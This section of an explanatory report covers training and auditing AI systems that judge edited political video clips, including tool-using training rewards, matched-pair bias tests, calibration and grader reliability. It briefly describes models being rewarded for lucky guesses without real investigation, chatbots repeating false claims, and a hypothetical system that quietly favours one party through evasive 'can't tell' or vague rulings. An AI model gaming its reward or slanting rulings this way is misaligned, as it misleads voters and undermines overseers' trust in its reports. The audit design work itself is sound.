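Developers could add a reward that doesn't depend on popularity. A draft note on the *Panorama* edit would receive no helpfulness reward until a checker had confirmed the 55-minute gap against the full recording. A second reward could come from testing what viewers believed after reading the note. This would favour notes that inform people, but it would cost far more than collecting ratings and has not been tested.

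### Training models to use tools

Training can also reward a model for how it investigates. In *OmniVL-Guard Pro*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to search the web, extract video frames, enlarge parts of a picture and look for signs of tampering. The model first learned from 69,323 examples of tool use, some produced by larger models and the rest by earlier versions of itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers in the right format and penalised repetition.

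A model can guess correctly after a useless search, so the final stage of training added another model to check the investigation. This checker gives a score of 1 if the evidence supports the answer, 0.5 if the support is incomplete and 0 if there is none. When the answer is correct, the system multiplies the whole reward by this score, so a reward of 1.5 falls to 0.75 if the support is incomplete and to 0 if the answer was a lucky guess. The system doesn't check wrong answers and can still reward them for good formatting, so a wrong answer may receive a higher reward than a lucky guess.

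The correct answer that used the fewest tools also gets a bonus. This saves time, but it could encourage a model to stop at the first matching video, a mistake models already made on EVID-Bench.

The table compares the trained model with Qwen3VL, a much larger general model that had no special training for the task.

| Test | Qwen3VL | OmniVL-Guard Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with text, from a dataset used in training | 54.3% | 81.3% |
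| Videos with text, from an unfamiliar dataset | 59.8% | 68.1% |
| Claims about recent events | 55.7% | 86.5% |

Training also helped on unfamiliar videos, but the lead shrank from 27 percentage points to eight. Search mattered most for recent events, where removing it cut the model's accuracy from 86.5% to 62.3%.

These results provide little evidence about selective edits. Much of the training data was AI-generated or tampered media, though it also included real photographs with the wrong captions. The model has no tool for lining up a clip with a longer recording, which it would need to find the gap in the *Panorama* clip. Its training also rewards one correct answer per question, much like the training that left Ni and colleagues' reasoning models worse at predicting close splits.

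Prasad and Chakravarthi trained their model to mark misleading words as well as give a verdict. They combined three losses:

total loss = 0.5 × verdict loss + 0.3 × word loss + 0.2 × type loss

The type of manipulation might be a replaced caption or a changed detail. The model's verdicts were accurate, but it often marked no words. Prasad and Chakravarthi suspect that a single summary of the picture and caption is too coarse for picking out individual words. A developer who wants the model to explain its verdicts therefore has to test the explanations separately, even if the model learned to produce both together.

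### One verdict or separate steps

The simplest design takes in a clip and returns a verdict. It needs only one label per example, and it can be more accurate than a chain of steps. On GroundLie360, a detector trained to give a single verdict was 76.1% accurate, compared with 62.9% for Yang and colleagues' multi-step system. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the multi-step system wasn't trained for the task and the two weren't tested on the same set of videos.

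Separate steps let errors build up. If a system has to find the record, list the differences, identify the implied claim and choose a label, and it gets each step right 90% of the time independently of the others, it will get all four right only 66% of the time. Yang and colleagues saw this happen when an early mistake about whether a video was fake, or what kind of fake it was, ruined the later search for the misleading part.

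But when the steps are separate, a person can correct one of them. Suppose a system finds the 55-minute gap in the *Panorama* clip but passes the clip because it worded the implied claim so loosely that the claim is true. A reviewer can rewrite the claim and rerun only the final step, and the developer can use the correction to train the step that failed. If the system gave only a verdict, the reviewer could only mark it wrong. Similarly, Li and Bakker separated research from writing so they could check how their AI writer collected and used its evidence.

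Shen and colleagues' checker is a compromise because one model does the whole task but has to show its reasoning. In their tests, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answers raised the average score by 21.6 points over learning from examples. Adding the trained checker increased that gain to 28.2 points, but using an untrained model as the checker reduced it to 16.3.

The checker learned its standards from three commercial AI models, and Shen and colleagues discarded examples that two of the models scored differently. This makes the training data cleaner, but it removes many of the borderline cases a checker most needs to learn. It also leaves in any mistake that all three models share. For political clips, people should score the investigations on which the models disagree, and the checker should learn from the distribution of those people's scores.

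For edited footage, training a model to judge in separate steps is better than training it to give a single verdict, because people can check most of the steps' answers against a recording. A developer could still train a single-verdict model as well and send a clip to a human reviewer whenever the two methods disagree. Nobody has yet tested this combination on selective edits.

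## Auditing the judgements

AI companies, broadcasters and others already test chatbots for political bias and for accuracy about the news. These tests mostly use written questions, so an outsider who wants to know how a system judges edited footage needs a different test. The existing tests are still useful as models, though they have some weaknesses to avoid.

### What existing audits measured

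Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

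Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny political stories and for persuasion, which have little to do with judging a clip. The prompts are public, so developers could train on them, and scores this high leave little room to tell newer models apart.

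Pairing would work for footage too, but the grading would have to change. Anthropic's grader compares two answers with each other, not with a recording, so a model that was equally wrong about both sides could still score well.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for personal political opinions, one-sided coverage, language that amplified or dismissed the user's view, and unjustified refusals. The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

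OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. That figure covers all replies, and few users ask politically slanted questions, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. The test left out web search, which a system usually needs to judge a clip.

The largest study of AI assistants' news accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" They rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

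They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common kinds were poor sourcing (31%), inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, and the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37%. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

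The coordinators checked every problem that a journalist had rated significant. This removes false alarms but does less to catch errors that the journalists missed. ChatGPT's default model also changed after the tests in May and June 2025 and before publication that October. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) calls for continuing independent monitoring, partly because AI changes quickly.

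NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat known falsehoods. In August 2025 it put ten false claims to each of ten chatbots, asking about each claim neutrally, then with a leading question, then as someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The test included no true claims for comparison.

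None of these audits tested how chatbots judge footage. Full Fact's trial included real pictures and video but gave no error rate. EVID-Bench uses edited footage but has no matched political pairs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its 222 videos are too few to compare types of manipulation in detail.

### Choosing the clips

An auditor should make new edits from recordings that are only days or weeks old. The models can't have trained on those clips, and a search won't turn up a fact-check of them. The full recordings should be online for the system to find, but the edited clips should stay private so that they don't mislead anyone.

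The worked examples below use 800 clips, half of them misleading and half fair. The misleading and fair edits should have similar numbers of cuts. Both halves should also include unedited footage, with false captions in the misleading half and true captions in the fair half.

The audit needs many fair clips because wrong flags should be rare, and rare errors are hard to measure in a small sample. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged three of EVID-Bench's 60 authentic videos, or 5%, but with so few videos the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. If it wrongly flagged 20 of 400 fair clips, the rate would also be 5%, but the plausible range would be only about 3% to 8%. The auditor should report this rate separately, since a good overall score can hide it.

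The audit should include some clips whose full record the system can't find, so that the right answer is "can't tell". Anthropic uses a similar design in a test of social stereotypes, which asks questions once with too little information to answer and once with enough. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered "unknown" every time when it had too little information, and got 89.9% right when it had enough. In the latter case, it was slightly more likely to say the answer couldn't be determined when the right answer confirmed a stereotype.

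A system could favour a party by saying "can't tell" about that party's misleading clips while ruling firmly on the other's. The auditor should therefore count "can't tell" as a ruling.

Anyone can test a chatbot by uploading a clip, but moderation classifiers are harder for outsiders to test. In *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) audited three companies' closed classifiers, which tell advertisers which web pages to avoid. The advertising code on some news sites reveals the ratings, so the researchers could collect them for 4,352 articles without the companies' help. The companies disagreed about whether an article was safe for 41.57% of the articles that all three had rated.

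That comparison shows inconsistency even without a correct answer for each article, though it can't show which company was right. An auditor couldn't safely copy the method by posting misleading clips on a live platform, so the platform would have to provide a private way to submit them.

### Scoring each step

A single accuracy score doesn't show where a system went wrong, so the auditor should score four steps separately.

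| Step | What the system receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the source | The clip and its caption | It finds a recording that contains the missing passage, or evidence of the true time and place |
| Stating the implied claim | The clip and its caption | Its wording matches what a panel of viewers concluded from the clip |
| Choosing the category | The clip, the full record, the implied claim and one scheme's written definitions | Its category matches the reference answer |
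| Wording the ruling | All of the above and the correct category | The ruling corrects the false belief, the record supports every statement, and nothing in it guesses at motive |

The auditor should also test the system on the whole task unaided. Suppose it chooses the right category for 55% of clips when working alone, but for 90% when the auditor supplies the full record and the implied claim. Its main weakness is then in finding the record or identifying the claim, and clearer category definitions wouldn't help much.

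### The matched-pair calculation

Each matched pair has two clips with the same kind of edit, one that helps Party A and one that helps Party B. Unlike raw totals of flagged clips, matched pairs don't depend on what each party happens to post.

Suppose a system gives both clips the same ruling in 360 of 400 pairs. In the other 40, it is harsher on the clip that helps Party A 27 times and on the clip that helps Party B 13 times. Only these 40 pairs can show which way the system leans. If it has no lean, each of them is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, compares the two counts:

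z = (27 − 13) / √(27 + 13) = 14 / 6.32 ≈ 2.2

The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 27 to 13, in either direction, about 3.8% of the time.

This is moderate evidence that the system was harsher on Party A's clips in this kind of test. The lean is fairly small, at a net 14 pairs out of 400, or 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 6.6). The headline "twice as harsh on Party A" would be misleading, because the system treated 90% of the pairs alike.

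The result doesn't show why the system leaned, whether anyone intended it to, or whether the 360 matching rulings were correct. It also doesn't show which rulings in the 27 pairs were wrong. If most of those pairs contain fair edits, the system is wrongly flagging Party A's clips, but if most contain misleading edits, it is catching Party A's and missing Party B's.

A model's answer to the same question can also vary between runs. The auditor can run each clip five times and use the majority ruling, but shouldn't count the five runs as separate pairs. Counting them separately could raise z to almost 5 without any new clips.

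An auditor who tested 20 unbiased systems would expect about one to cross the significance threshold by chance. The auditor should therefore publish the plan in advance and repeat any striking result with new pairs. But a failed repeat wouldn't show that the system is unbiased, because even if its true lean is exactly 27 to 13, a second audit of the same size would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

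### Why real politicians are hard to match

The calculation assumes that the two clips differ only in whom they help, which is rarely true of clips of famous politicians. In June 2024, the clip of Joe Biden starting to sit down in Normandy and the image of Donald Trump holding his son's hand both made a politician look frail, and longer footage corrected both. But one is a trimmed video and the other a still image, and a model may have read much more about Biden's clip. Either difference could explain why the model ruled differently on them.

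The same cut can affect viewers differently depending on who is speaking. If an editor removes a condition from a sentence supporting a tax rise, viewers may find the result believable from one party's politician and suspicious from another's. The auditor can swap the names in a transcript, but swapping the speakers in a video would create a deepfake.

There are three partial solutions:

- **Little-known politicians.** Editors can cut speeches by legislators from both parties in the same debate, filmed by the same cameras. Models probably know little about them, but may treat Trump or Biden differently.
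- **One speech, two cuts.** One cut makes the speaker sound harsher and the other milder, as the BBC's and Michael Prescott's cuts did to Trump's speech, but the two should be similar in size.
- **One clip, two accounts.** The auditor changes only the party of the person who posted it. This tests whether the system reacts to the source, but not whether it reacts to the speaker.

The auditor should report results for each kind of pair separately. Before the test, people from both parties should watch each pair and say whether its two clips mislead to the same degree. Dropping the pairs they dispute leaves pairs that are better matched, but it may also remove the clips most likely to reveal bias, so the auditor should publish how many pairs were dropped.

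### Rewording, political views and confidence

A toolkit that the BBC and EBU published alongside the study lists oversensitivity to a question's wording as one way assistants fail. To test for this, the auditor can ask about each clip in several equivalent ways. For example, "Is this clip misleading?" and "Does this clip give a false impression?" should get the same ruling. "Is this footage real?" is a different question and should get a different answer for the *Panorama* clip.

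The auditor also has to repeat the identical question to measure how much the rulings vary when the wording stays the same. If 6% of rulings change on a repeat and 15% change after rewording, the wording probably accounts for about nine percentage points.

In another version of the test, the auditor tells the model that the user is a Republican or a Democrat. OpenAI accepts that a model may mirror a user's tone, but wants its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral. That standard is sensible for clips too. The auditor can count how many rulings move towards the user's side and how many move away, then apply the matched-pair calculation to those counts.

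Audits should report results separately for each party, because OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal questions affected its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. In some tests, the user should also reveal their politics several messages before the clip appears, a case that Anthropic's single-message test can't cover.

Calibration means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system gives 80% confidence to each of 200 rulings, about 160 should be correct. The numbers below are invented.

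| Stated confidence | Rulings | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 200 | 142 | 71% | 9 points |
| 95% | 500 | 410 | 82% | 13 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives more weight to larger groups:

(100 × 2 + 200 × 9 + 500 × 13) / 800 ≈ 10.6 percentage points

This system is overconfident, especially when its stated confidence is highest. If a platform published every ruling to which the system assigned 95% confidence, without human review, 18% of those rulings would be wrong.

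The auditor should report accuracy as well as calibration. If half the clips mislead, a system that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. The auditor should also check calibration separately for each party's clips, because a system that is overconfident about one party and underconfident about the other can look well calibrated on average.

### Who supplies the answers, and who grades them

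An auditor who makes the edits already knows where the cuts are and what is missing. A panel of ordinary viewers can establish what the clip implies by watching it before they see the full record. The category is harder to establish because experts often agree on the evidence but choose different labels, as the specialists in *NewsBench* did.

To audit the categories a system assigns, the auditor should ask fact-checkers and people from both parties to categorize each clip independently, and record any disagreement. If nine out of ten choose the same category, the auditor can reasonably mark a different answer wrong. If they split five to five, the auditor should accept either category and grade the system on whether it got the facts right and acknowledged the dispute.

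The judges' own interests can also affect their ratings. In the BBC/EBU study, journalists rated answers that often drew on their own organisations' reporting. They were well placed to spot a misquotation, but they also had a stake in how assistants treat news publishers. The BBC shouldn't be the only judge of a clip like *Panorama*'s, and neither should the White House or the company whose model is being tested.

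AI graders make large audits affordable, but agreement between them doesn't prove accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of judgements about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%.

AI graders can apply the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one only acknowledged that the issue was complex, without engaging with the request. Claude failed such pairs. The choice of grader affected Llama 4's score the most.

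This kind of error could hide bias in how a system judges clips. The system might explain exactly how an edit misrepresented one party's politician, but say only that a clip of the other party's politician "has been debated". A lenient grader would count both answers as adequate.

If the AI grader is biased towards one party, it could produce a 27 to 13 split from a system that treats both sides alike. People should therefore regrade all 40 pairs with different rulings, which is only 80 rulings, without knowing which system wrote them. They should also check a random sample of the 360 pairs that the grader counted as having the same ruling, since it may have missed differences.

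### What to publish

After each round, the auditor should publish the definitions, the reference answers and any disagreements over them, the system's rulings, and the graders' scores. The auditor can list the cut times for each misleading clip and link to the full recording, so that other researchers can rebuild the clip without anyone being given a version that is ready to share. The next round needs new clips because the answers to the old ones are public.

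Companies that run these systems should publish the rules their models follow, with the date of each change. They should also log every ruling with the clip, caption, model version, developer's instructions, sources and stated confidence. Platforms can publish the log entries for rulings on public posts. Chatbot conversations are private, so companies could instead let an independent auditor inspect a sample with the users' details removed.

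Corrections should show what changed. When Anthropic corrected an error in its bias test, for example, it added a dated note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had acknowledged opposing views in 35% of its answers, not 28%. Where it can, the platform should also notify people who saw a wrong ruling on a clip, because most of them won't come back to check.

Smith and colleagues want publishers to be able to appeal wrong classifications of their articles. For clips, the person who posted the footage, the people shown in it and viewers should be able to appeal. They should have to say whether they dispute the facts, the implied claim or the category, because each requires different evidence. For example, if the minister's office supplies the full speech, a ruling of "can't tell" can become a finding that someone cut a condition from the speech.

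Someone who had no part in the original ruling should decide the appeal and give reasons. Platforms should publish how many appeals succeed and how long they take. The time matters because a correction that arrives after an election is too late to inform voters.
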